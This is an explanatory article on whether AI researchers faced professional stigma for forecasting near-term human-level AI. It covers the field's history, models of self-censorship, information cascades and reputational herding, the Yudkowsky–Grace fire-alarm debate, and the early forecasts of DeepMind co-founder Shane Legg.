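# The Stigma Attached to Forecasting Near-Term Human-Level AI

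## How human-level AI became a goal researchers avoided naming

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly all the mental work that people can. The founders of AI research set out in the 1950s to build it, and some expected it soon. By the 1990s most of their successors were working on smaller problems and said little about the larger aim. Since then, several researchers have reported that talking about human-level AI, and especially predicting it soon, could damage a person's standing in the field.

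People disagree about how much of a stigma there was. Some researchers describe a threat to their careers. Others attribute the silence to caution the field had learned from a long run of failed predictions, and some critics think "hype" accurately describes many of the early forecasts. More recently, some people in AI companies and AI safety groups have complained of the opposite pressure, to predict early dates.

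### Definitions

*Artificial intelligence*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a strict and a loose sense in which people use "human-level". In the strict sense, a machine must match people in every capacity that makes up human intelligence. In the loose sense, its capacities need only match ours in the aggregate, so a machine can qualify even if it is very poor at some things and far better than people at others. The entry acknowledges that it is unclear how to weigh one capacity against another.

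Surveys of AI researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Since the 2000s, human-level AI as a research goal has commonly been called artificial general intelligence (AGI). A forecast date means little unless readers know whether it refers to HLMI or AGI.

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a person's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. It is most informative when given as probabilities by date. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100, the median forecast is 2045, the date by which this person thinks arrival is as likely as not. The median leaves out much of the forecast, including the 10% chance of arrival by 2030, which matters a lot to anyone who thinks such machines could be dangerous. For a group, the median is the middle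 answer when the answers are put in order. Short timelines predict that human-level AI will arrive soon and long timelines that it is far off, but what counts as short has changed. A forecast of twenty-five years seemed short in 2005 and would seem long now.

Stigma here means a social or professional penalty for stating a forecast, however well supported it is. A hiring committee that rejects a candidate for predicting an early date, without looking at the argument, is stigmatizing the forecast, while a reviewer who reads the argument and finds a flaw is only disagreeing. Real cases are often harder to classify, because someone who has seen twenty such predictions fail has some reason to dismiss the next one without reading it.

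Open disagreement can also be friendly. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. A machine passes the test if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. Both men published their reasons along with the terms of the bet.

### Failed promises and the AI winter

Early AI researchers made large promises. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in a 1957 talk that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who worked in AI for fifty years, reprints the remark in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010). In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In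 the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* None of this happened on time, and funders lost patience. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill caused funding difficulties in the 1970s. In the United States, a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists, gave way to what researchers called the "AI winter". Between 1987 and 1989 the budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for basic AI and a related program fell from $47 million to $31 million, and several AI companies closed. Nilsson partly blames AI researchers, who had motives to exaggerate. Afterward they lowered their aims, and some stopped calling their work "artificial intelligence" and called it machine learning, informatics or knowledge-based systems instead. Embarrassment may not explain all of the relabelling, because sponsors had turned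 to buying data mining, networks and databases, and AI methods were easier to sell as components of those.

### Nilsson's complaint

Nilsson had seen other computer scientists look down on AI for most of his career. In January 1981, while planning a talk, he wrote to leading figures in computing to ask what they thought of the field. The engineer John Pierce replied with a slogan, "Artificial intelligence is real stupidity". The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra replied with *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson*, in which he granted that automatic theorem proving was a respectable branch of AI but had little good to say about the rest. Nilsson recalls that many computer scientists thought AI was a fringe activity that housed charlatans. In 1961, when he interviewed at SRI, a research institute in California, a researcher there had warned him against joining the work on neural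 networks, the brain-inspired programs from which today's AI systems descend. The researcher said such work was "premature" and could damage his reputation.

Nilsson then writes, in a complaint that later writers quote, that concern for "respectability" has had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". He reports hearing colleagues say that the field had finally made solid progress and should not risk its reputation. One result, in his view, was a drift away from "strong AI", by which he means the attempt to mechanize human-level intelligence, and toward "weak AI", programs that help people think. (The philosopher John Searle had introduced the terms in 1980 for a different purpose, to argue about whether a computer could have a mind.) Nilsson had nothing against weak AI, but he regretted the drift. He considered a machine that could match the human brain one of the great prizes in science,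 and he thought researchers should accept the risk of pursuing it.

Nilsson's passage is limited evidence because he names none of the colleagues he overheard, doesn't say how many there were, and hedges with "I think" and "some". Later accounts have been less cautious. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, quoted the lines in *Superintelligence* (2014) to support the suggestion that the field's history may have left many mainstream researchers wary of grand ambition. He added that Minsky, Patrick Winston and John McCarthy, who named the field, had echoed the feeling. Ciro Santilli, who reproduces Bostrom's passage on a personal website, introduces it with the much stronger claim that researchers this century have been very afraid even to try for AGI because people might take them for cranks.

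Some founders of the field gave reasons other than fear for the retreat from human-level AI. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that many people had "mistakenly" redefined the field, sometimes in ways that ruled out human-level AI altogether, but he attributed this to slow progress and the demand to exploit what researchers had already discovered. Nilsson himself also gave another explanation in *Routes to the Summit*, the summary of a talk, which compares AI to an unclimbed mountain. The early pitches were easy, and the climbers predicted that they would reach the top soon. When the climb became difficult, some decided it was nobler to use their gear to help people along the route. As the gear improved, more of them left for the "green valleys" of biology, business and defense, where it was immediately useful. On this account, researchers gave up the goal of human-level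 AI because they had found something better to do.

Nilsson's complaint is also about a goal rather than a forecast. A researcher may drop human-level AI as an aim because it looks a century away, not to hide a belief that it will come soon. Nilsson, the most quoted witness to the field's timidity, wanted colleagues to aim at human-level AI openly, but he did not expect it soon himself. In the book he says only that it will probably come sometime in this century, and in *Routes to the Summit* he allows that it might take another fifty years or longer. He was also rather cool toward people who did offer dates. Kurzweil had predicted a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology driven by self-improving machines, for 2045. Nilsson calls some of Kurzweil's predictions outlandish and notes that the whole idea had "provoked much derision".

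He did not visibly suffer for his views either. After the warning of 1961 he spent twenty-three years at SRI, where he worked on neural networks among other things, and the engineering society IEEE later gave him its "Neural-Network Pioneer" award. He also became president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. His career shows what a senior and well-liked figure could say without being penalized, but it is very little evidence of how a doctoral student would have been treated.

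### The employment test

Nilsson argued for the old goal several times. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he described how the field had moved from general problem solvers to "performance programs", each highly competent in one small area. He claimed that AI was starting another transition, back toward programs with general, humanlike competence that would use the specialized programs as tools. Ten years later he argued for the goal again in "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", published in *AI Magazine*, the association's journal.

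In the 2005 article, Nilsson claimed that if machines had real human-level intelligence, people could automate most of the tasks that humans do for pay. He argued for building one general-purpose system rather than a special-purpose system for each task. The general-purpose system would learn, and people could teach it, as they teach a new employee, to do any of thousands of jobs. It would begin with a minimal, although extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning, and would gain the rest through education.

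Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" to measure progress. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the key passage. The tester goes through a list of occupations, judges whether a machine can do each job acceptably, and reports the share that machines can do. If machines could do 300 of 1,500 listed jobs, the score would be 20%. Nilsson used an actual list, America's Job Bank, which cataloged more than 1,500 occupations. The slides for his 2008 Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, show a sample: paralegal, dishwasher, computer programmer, roofer's helper, geographer, marriage and family counselor.

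The test's main advantage over the Turing test, which a machine either passes or fails, is that it measures progress as a fraction that can rise year by year. Someone who claims that human-level AI is near can be asked what the figure is today. Whether such tests were useful to researchers was a concern at the time. In the same volume of the magazine, Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, judged tests by whether they help AI researchers make progress.

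One weakness of Nilsson's test is that it counts every occupation equally, so geographers carry the same weight as retail salespeople, although there are vastly more salespeople. A more serious weakness is that fifteen hundred separate programs, each good at one job, could together score 100%. Nilsson plainly did not want that, but the scoring allows it, so the test measures how much work machines can do without showing whether any of them is general.

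Nilsson's test is also harder than it looks from the present, because much of the list is manual work. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The definitions narrowed to mastery of cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A machine could meet that standard and still fail Nilsson's test because it couldn't wash dishes. His economic measure has lasted better than his list. The charter of the AI company OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

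As for the transition that Nilsson had announced in 1995, it was slow to come. Near the end of the 2008 lecture a slide lists the many fields that were then using AI's tools, from genomics to business, and closes: "But Little Work is Being Done Toward HLAI. Why?" (HLAI was his abbreviation for human-level AI.)

### The name "AGI"

By then a small group of researchers had taken up the neglected goal under a new name, "artificial general intelligence." The first person known to have used the term is Mark Gubrud, who wrote about the military uses of new technology, in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He used it for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations. Hardly anyone noticed the term, and it was later reinvented.

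Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book of essays on machines with broad, humanlike abilities. Shane Legg, who had an early forecast of his own and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". According to *agi (disambiguation)*, a newsletter essay by Jasmine Sun, the name was also meant to organize a budding community and distinguish its work from research on "narrow" AI, systems that do one task. Goertzel's loose definition required a system to understand and control itself reasonably well, to handle many kinds of difficult problem in different settings, and to learn how to deal with problems it had known nothing about when it was built. This standard is stranger and more demanding than Nilsson's, which does not depend on what goes on inside the machine.

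IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. According to Mitchell's account in Scientific American, some researchers felt that their colleagues were spending too much effort on single tasks like this and losing sight of AI's original goal of broadly capable machines. They wanted a new term for that goal because "artificial intelligence", which had once meant exactly that, by then also covered chess programs and data mining.

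The community built its own institutions, including an Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, chaired by Goertzel, which sponsored meetings. A first workshop met in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and a regular conference series began in Memphis in 2008. Another workshop followed the second conference, in October 2009 at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, where participants tried to map the way to human-level AI. The result was *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), by Adams, Arel and ten colleagues. They took Nilsson's 2005 statement as their practical goal but acknowledged that they shared little else. They had begun with neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed target, and they remarked that there are nearly as many designs for AGI as people working on it. Borrowing from child psychology, they eventually arranged test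 scenarios by the stage of human development each required, from infancy to adulthood, but prescribed no route between them.

A separate conference series is ambiguous evidence of stigma. Researchers may found one because they cannot get a hearing at the main meetings, or only because they share a specialty, as is common in computer science. The publication record suggests that researchers could write about human-level AI as a goal in a mainstream venue. *AI Magazine*, published by the main professional association in the United States, printed "Eye on the Prize" in 1995, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" in 2005 and "Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence" in 2012. These articles do not show whether a less established researcher could have written "within twenty years" in the same pages and kept colleagues' respect.

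AGI's association with the singularity, an idea many in the field found absurd, probably hurt the term's reputation. Goertzel was also director of research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an organization concerned with the promise and danger of machines more intelligent than people. Mainstream researchers who came across the new term in the 2000s were likely to find it alongside talk of the singularity.

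### The case for narrow problems

Many researchers had substantive reasons for declining the larger goal. At the field's national convention in 1984, while the expert-systems boom was still on, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel on the possible "Dark Ages" of AI. He spoke of deep unease among those who had been in the field for more than a few years, and urged them to prevent an "AI Winter" by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". The funding cuts came a few years later. He had judged the danger correctly, and it is difficult to see his caution as cowardice.

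There was also a technical reason. Many programs of the period searched through possibilities, whose number multiplied at every step. With three choices at each step, a search ten steps deep involves 88,572 positions, and one twenty steps deep involves billions. A method that looked brilliant on a toy problem could be useless on a real one, so researchers could infer very little from early success about how near they were to general intelligence. The mathematician Jacob Schwartz, who ran the DARPA office that funded AI from 1987 to 1989, made this criticism and oversaw some of the cuts, including the cancellation of one of Nilsson's projects. Yet in 1987 Schwartz also wrote that if anyone did create artificial intelligences, superintelligent ones might soon follow and bring "a new economics, a new sociology, and a new history".

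Researchers were also drawn to narrow problems because they could tell whether they had solved them, while claims of progress toward general intelligence were harder to verify. The only branch of AI that Dijkstra called respectable was theorem proving, where a finished proof is what the letter calls a result of "undeniable solidity".

Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, rejected the goal itself, an objection that later critics of AGI have taken further. They argued that airplanes fly without imitating birds and that programs already outperform people in many areas, so human level is an arbitrary and in some ways too modest target. They added that "human cognition is not in short supply". Nilsson answered that human labor is expensive, so employers will always want machines that can replace it, and that scientists will go on building models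 of the mind to understand the brain. He was predicting that people will pursue human-level AI, which does not quite address Hayes and Ford's objection about whether they should.

Some researchers who stayed with narrow problems felt disparaged by advocates of AGI. Joanna Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, was doing AI research when the term "AGI" spread, and remembers it as "a pejorative". She told Scientific American that it split the field arbitrarily into people with a meaningful purpose and people who were supposedly wasting their effort on frivolous ones. The writings of AGI's advocates partly support her account. Adams and colleagues describe a field that, after many valiant efforts, "largely settled for" narrow systems, and McCarthy thought those who had redefined AI were mistaken. A researcher who had spent a decade on machine vision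 could fairly hear condescension in both remarks, though neither is abusive.

Bryson adds that many supposedly frivolous narrow goals, such as teaching a computer to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence in general. Another example is predicting the next word of a text. For decades this was a modest engineering problem, useful in speech recognition, and it became the training task behind the large language models that many people now discuss as steps toward AGI.

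## How fear of ridicule could distort forecasts

If some of the researchers who said little about human-level AI expected it soon, fear of ridicule could have made the field look more skeptical than it was, and could eventually have made it more skeptical. Economists and psychologists have studied several ways this can happen, mostly among investors and among bystanders at emergencies.

### Silence and what newcomers hear

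The simplest mechanism is self-censorship, in which people hide a view for fear of being penalized for it. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within twenty years and 60 expect it later. If all of the 60 say so but half of the 40 keep quiet, an observer hears from 80 people, 20 of whom gave the earlier forecast, and concludes that 25% of the field holds that view when 40% does.

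Fear of ridicule distorts an observer's estimate of opinion when it silences one side more than the other. In a group of 100 people, 40 might expect human-level AI soon and 60 might expect it later. If half of each side kept quiet, the observer would hear 20 short forecasts out of 50, which is the correct 40%. If late dates were the embarrassing ones, half of the 60 might keep quiet while all 40 spoke. The observer would then hear 40 short forecasts out of 70 and put support for short timelines at 57%.

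The 20 silent researchers also observe their own field. Each hears the same 25% and may conclude that fewer colleagues agree with them than actually do. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and wrongly think that few others do. It can reinforce itself: if the apparent lack of support persuades another ten to stop talking, the observer hears the view from 10 of the 70 who still speak, or 14%, although nobody has changed their mind.

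Beliefs begin to change when new people arrive. Suppose that, of 100 newcomers, 40 would adopt short timelines and 60 long ones if they all studied the evidence, but only 60 of the 100 study it. The other 40 defer, adopting views in the proportions they hear, 25% short and 75% long. Short timelines are then held by 24 of those who study the evidence and 10 of those who defer, for a total of 34 instead of 40. If half of those 34 keep quiet, the next generation hears short timelines from 17 of the 83 people who speak, about 20%, and the number holding the view keeps falling until it settles between 31 and 32. If every newcomer had deferred, short timelines would have dropped from 40% to 25%, then to 14% and 8%, and would eventually have disappeared even though the evidence had not changed.

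An anonymous survey corrects for silence. If the original 100 researchers trust the promise of anonymity, the surveyor will count all 40. Among the newcomers, the surveyor will count only 34, because the missing six sincerely hold a view they picked up from a misleading sample and will give the same answer however secret the survey is.

### Cascades and selection

Deferring to colleagues is often sensible, but it can lead a whole field to the wrong conclusion. In an information cascade, people adopt a view because others hold it, so their agreement reflects little independent evidence. Economists set out the basic theory in two separate papers in 1992. Suppose each researcher privately gets a hint, "soon" or "far off", that is right 70% of the time. They then announce their conclusions in turn, without giving reasons. If the first two both say "far off", a third researcher whose own hint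 was "soon" has two hints against one and does best to say "far off" too. Everyone afterward is in the same position, so their announcements add no information. The cascade settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however many researchers there are (assuming that people follow their own hint in a tie). A majority vote of 100 private hints would almost never be wrong.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of thirty years of research on information cascades, lists inaccurate decisions and a "complete blockage of learning" among their possible results. It also notes that cascades can be fragile, because they rest on so little evidence that a modest amount of new public evidence can reverse them. A cascade can form without anyone being afraid, and it can form around an early date for human-level AI as easily as a late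 one, so a mistaken consensus is not in itself a sign of stigma.

Selection changes the balance of opinion in a field even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers have short timelines. If 10 of those 40 leave or never get hired, the share with short timelines falls to 30 of 90, or 33%, and a survey of the field will miss the ten who are gone. If Nilsson had heeded the warning he received at SRI in 1961, he would have been missing from any later poll of neural-network researchers. But selection can also favor short timelines, because people who think human-level AI is close have an extra reason to work on it.

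### Reputational herding

John Maynard Keynes remarked in 1936 that failing conventionally hurts a person's reputation less than succeeding unconventionally. The economists Scharfstein and Stein (1990) formalized this idea in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showing that managers who worry about their standing in the job market can rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information.

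*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), a set of slides for a London School of Economics reading group, works through the model step by step. Manager A decides whether to make an investment that will turn out well or badly, and manager B then decides after seeing what A did. Each manager is either "smart" or "dumb", and nobody knows which, including the managers. Each gets a private signal about the investment, which is informative if the manager is smart and noise if the manager is dumb. Two smart managers always get the same signal, because they are observing the same truth. Everyone later sees how the investment turned out and revises their estimate of how likely each manager is to be smart. The managers care only about that estimate.

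Suppose that success and failure are equally likely, that half of all managers are smart, and that a smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time. Manager A declines to invest, which reveals a bad signal, but manager B's signal is good. The two signals cancel out, so B thinks the investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. If employers take B's choice as an honest report of B's signal, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities that B is smart.

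| B's choice | If it proves right | If it proves wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict A and invest | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| Copy A and decline | 65% | 46% | 56% |

Employers initially put the chance that manager B is smart at 50%. If B is wrong alone, their estimate falls to 13%, but if B and manager A are both wrong, it falls only to 46%. Being right alone also leaves B with a lower reputation than being right along with A, because two smart managers would have agreed, so a disagreement proves that at least one of them is dumb. B therefore copies A, and no one else learns of B's good signal. Employers who realize that B is copying learn nothing about B and keep their estimate at 50%.

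To apply the model to AI, suppose A is an established researcher who has said that human-level AI is far off, and B is a student who sees signs that it is near. The student is in one way worse off than the manager, because investments succeed or fail within a few years, while a forecast of human-level AI may go unsettled until long after the student needs a job. With the same numbers, employers who don't yet know the outcome put B's chance of being smart at 33% if B disagrees with A and at 60% if B agrees.

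Scharfstein and Stein thought that the effect required smart managers to make correlated errors. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this is true only when the starting odds are such that managers learn nothing about their own ability from their signals, as with the even odds in the example above. When the odds are uneven, B may herd even if smart managers' signals are independent. So a field that already thinks human-level AI is probably far off has some reason to doubt the judgment of anyone who sees signs that it is near, even if the field's members share no source of evidence.

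Ottaviani and Sørensen also point out that reputational herding and cascades can each occur without the other. The difference matters for surveys because someone in a cascade has been persuaded and will give the same answer anonymously, while someone protecting a reputation may still hold a different view and admit it in private.

Some evidence for reputational herding comes from stock analysts. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compares analysts who won awards with runners-up of similar ability, and reports results consistent with a model in which people with high reputations herd less. That would fit Nilsson, who was well established when he complained about the field's timidity. But analysts find out fairly quickly whether they were right, so the result may not apply to forecasts that take decades to settle.

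### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about how social pressure affects people's response to the danger of advanced AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues that visible smoke is a better sign of fire than a ringing alarm, but that people leave when an alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. He predicted that no event short of a running AGI would do the same for AI. People could dispute every earlier sign, and those waiting for permission to worry would keep waiting.

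He argues that people mistake their own reluctance for uncertainty about the facts, and he offers a way to check. Someone who feels that a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years is too uncertain to act on can imagine that everyone else on Earth gave the same estimate and thought it right to act. If acting then feels different, the person was worried about other people's opinions.

Yudkowsky also gives reasons to distrust forecasts of late arrival. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "decades" when the wait really was decades, but he argues that the two situations feel the same to anyone who doesn't yet see how to solve the problem. The date depends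 on what the best-informed people know, he says, while most researchers judge by what they know themselves and by how hard the work is with current tools. His examples are picked from cases where experts were surprised, and without a count of the correct "decades away" forecasts they cannot show how often experts are late. They don't support early dates either, and Yudkowsky thinks confident timing is rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

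Yudkowsky's most direct evidence about stigma is an anecdote from a conference, where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two panelists gave tentative answers. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. Programs at the time scored between 50% and 60%. Yudkowsky recalls that a big breakthrough on the schemas came a few months later, though it fell short of 80%. He concluded that the panelists had not based their confidence on a model of future progress, and that they had been producing "socially desirable verbal behavior" to damp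 down hype.

The anecdote doesn't establish that much. Yudkowsky had asked for the least impressive impossible feat, and answering that requires knowing where the limit of progress will fall. A panelist could be quite sure that AGI lay well beyond the limit without knowing whether handling dishes from a dishwasher did too. The silence of two panelists is more suggestive, but Yudkowsky does not report what they thought.

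### The smoke-filled room

The essay relies on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out questionnaires in a room while white smoke came in through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups, or 38%. If the three had acted independently, each as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups. In another condition, a student sat with actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged, and answered any question with "I dunno". According to Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*, only one of ten students reported it, and the other nine kept working for the full six minutes as the room filled with smoke. The samples were small, though the differences between conditions were large.

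Yudkowsky explains the result as pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm faces. But the students who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. They took it for steam, air-conditioning vapor, smog or, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the others in the room. People are often wrong about why they did something, so this does not rule out embarrassment. But if the students sincerely thought there was no fire, the group had changed how they interpreted the smoke, and they were not hiding any alarm. If the same is true of AI forecasts, colleagues' calm has changed what researchers believe, and an anonymous survey cannot undo that.

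Another experiment from the same period is hard to explain with the embarrassment theory. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had participants overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Participants were slower to report it if they believed others were listening too, even though the listeners couldn't see one another. Darley and Latané attributed the delay to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act when others could. Similarly, a researcher who isn't ashamed to talk about AGI might still leave it to someone else to raise the subject.

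### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, replied to Yudkowsky at length in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She agrees that people take fewer precautions when others are watching, but argues that literal fire alarms don't solve this problem. In an unpublished rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed put even when a smoke alarm rang. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some diners were reportedly unwilling to leave before they had finished eating or paid. Grace thinks alarms work mainly by waking people and by carrying the authority of a school or fire brigade that will be annoyed with anyone who stays inside. Her evidence is mostly anecdotal, including a month of tweets about ignored alarms.

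She also thinks groups rarely need an alarm. Someone asks casually whether anyone can smell something, another person says they can, and the concern grows or fades as they compare impressions. Each person who risks looking foolish makes it easier for the next to speak up. Scientists came to worry about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA in roughly this way, with no single moment when everyone agreed. Once enough people have joined in, worrying can become a sign of belonging to a group that approves of it, which pressures some people to sound more alarmed than they are.

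Grace also questions whether fear of looking frightened is the right explanation. She finds it similarly hard to wear a cape in public, or to walk out of a room while everyone else stays. One alternative is that leaving implicitly asks the others to follow, which is humiliating if they don't. Announcing that you are stepping outside because you are unreasonably cautious should make leaving harder if the problem is looking fearful, and easier if the problem is seeming to claim leadership. She guesses that it would be easier. She adds that the groups may not have been the ones in error, since there was no fire. She still believes that the pressures against showing fear are somewhat stronger than the pressures in favor.

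Yudkowsky's prediction that no sign would make people agree AGI was near has held up well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has since met several of the milestones people once proposed, including Go and the Turing test, and that few people took any of them to mean AGI was imminent. (People would also have reacted this way if the milestones were poor measures of general intelligence.) So far, he looks less right that the embarrassment would last. People at leading AI companies now talk openly about AGI arriving within ten years, and they began to do so gradually and without an alarm, much as Grace's account would suggest. But Yudkowsky allowed that such talk might become respectable very shortly before AGI arrived, so he could still be right.

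The experiments support a more modest claim, that the presence of others affects how people respond to ambiguous evidence of danger. They don't establish that fear of ridicule causes this effect. They also don't imply that the effect always makes forecasts later, since people who conform to calm colleagues may also conform to alarmed ones.

### Telling stigma from honest doubt

Researchers who doubt that human-level AI is near can sound the same in public as researchers who expect it soon but fear ridicule. One way to tell them apart would be to ask the same people for forecasts both anonymously and under their own names, using the same definition of human-level AI. If stigma held forecasts back, the anonymous dates should be earlier, whereas sincere skeptics should give roughly the same date both times. A small gap would prove little, because people may also be more careful in public when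 others could act on what they say.

Researchers can also guess how their colleagues would answer. In the field of 100 described earlier, they would guess that 25% have short timelines when 40% do. If their guesses were consistently too low, that would show that the view is more common than it sounds, but fear of ridicule might not be the reason, since people with long timelines might just talk about them more.

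Documented penalties, such as a rejected application, a lost grant or a withdrawn job offer, are more direct evidence of stigma if the reason was recorded. The most useful comparison is with someone who predicted a late date on equally thin grounds. The field was punishing the early forecast itself only if the late forecaster escaped the penalty, since penalizing both would mean it was punishing loose forecasting. A lack of recorded penalties is weak evidence that there was no stigma, because people who keep their forecasts to themselves avoid being penalized for them.

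Finally, researchers might predict later dates than forecasters with no career at stake. Of these comparisons, only this one is likely to reveal a cascade, in which everyone is sincere and nobody has been penalized. If researchers were doubtful only for good reasons, both groups' forecasts should be off by similar amounts on the same questions. But people who forecast AI as a hobby tend to be enthusiasts, who will look farsighted whenever progress happens to be fast. A fairer comparison is with people who forecast many subjects and whose reputations depend on their accuracy.

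## The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI on saying "AGI" early

Shane Legg and Sam Altman both remember a time when people laughed at anyone who talked about AGI. Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought the company four years later. Altman co-founded OpenAI in late 2015 while running Y Combinator, a start-up investment firm. Both said openly that they wanted to build human-level AI, and both did very well, so they are poor examples of people harmed by a stigma. But they were hiring researchers and could see who hesitated. Each had also written about AI before he had an AI company to promote, so some of their recollections can be checked.

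### Legg and the "lunatic fringe"

Legg recalled on *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022) that the notion of AGI had been "lunatic fringe" ten or twelve years earlier. People in the field would roll their eyes and walk away, which he said happened to him several times. Some of them applied for jobs at DeepMind years later.

When Legg interviewed job applicants, he talked explicitly about how soon AGI could arrive and how dangerous it might be. He told TIME in 2023 that he wanted to see how they reacted, because many people found such ideas "completely bonkers" and he valued people who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art. He also recalled that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, had thought his forecast was "pretty crazy". Both changed their minds in 2023.

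Legg was chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind when he told this story, and it flatters him because the experts scoff and later change their minds. A blog comment he wrote before he had a company is better evidence. At the end of 2009, Legg reviewed his predictions for the year in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). When a reader complained in the comments about the endless quarrels on an AGI mailing list, Legg replied that few AGI researchers spend time arguing online. He said most of those he knew were hardly visible on the internet, and that they also kept the subject out of their published work "for fear of being labelled a crank" by other academics.

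Legg was describing self-censorship as it happened, among people he knew, though like Nilsson he named nobody. Few of the people he knew were working on AGI in 2009, and we can learn little from their fear about the thousands of AI researchers who had no interest in the subject. They were hiding a research goal. Some of them may also have expected AGI soon, but Legg's comment doesn't establish that.

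Legg was open about his forecast, even though he held an insecure job in 2009 as a postdoctoral researcher at University College London. That year he published the forecast under his own name and gave a talk about the singularity at the university's Gatsby Unit, where he was studying neuroscience. On Halloween he spoke to 50 people at a futurist meeting at Birkbeck College. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes Legg's last slide, which listed what he thought might be true by the early 2020s. Desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning), and they would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, some would get access to the largest supercomputers, and nobody would have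 a practical theory of how to make the result safe.

None of this seems to have hurt him at the university. In the December post, he mentions a suggestion that he and Gatsby neuroscientists write a journal paper on what AGI designers could learn from the brain.

The criticism Legg received under the post was polite and to the point. Carl Shulman, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked whether other people with similar knowledge would give similar dates. If they wouldn't, he argued, Legg needed to explain why they disagreed before he could be 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Legg answered that the few people he had asked who followed both neuroscience and AGI gave roughly similar estimates, and he admitted that this was quite likely a biased sample. Shulman then named a well-qualified person who disagreed very strongly, the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum.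 "Let's hope that he's right," Legg wrote, and added that he doubted cognitive science would help much with AGI. This was ordinary disagreement, and Shulman had found a real weakness, since someone who asks only people who sought out the same unusual combination of ideas will hear a lot of agreement.

### The forecast

Legg formed his view around 2001, when he was working as a software engineer and read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in 2023 for *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg took from the book that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Algorithms that could use both at large scale would therefore become more valuable, so people would look for them and very likely find some. Better algorithms would in turn make computing and data more valuable, which would attract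 more investment. Legg expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that big things would then start to happen and eventually lead to AGI.

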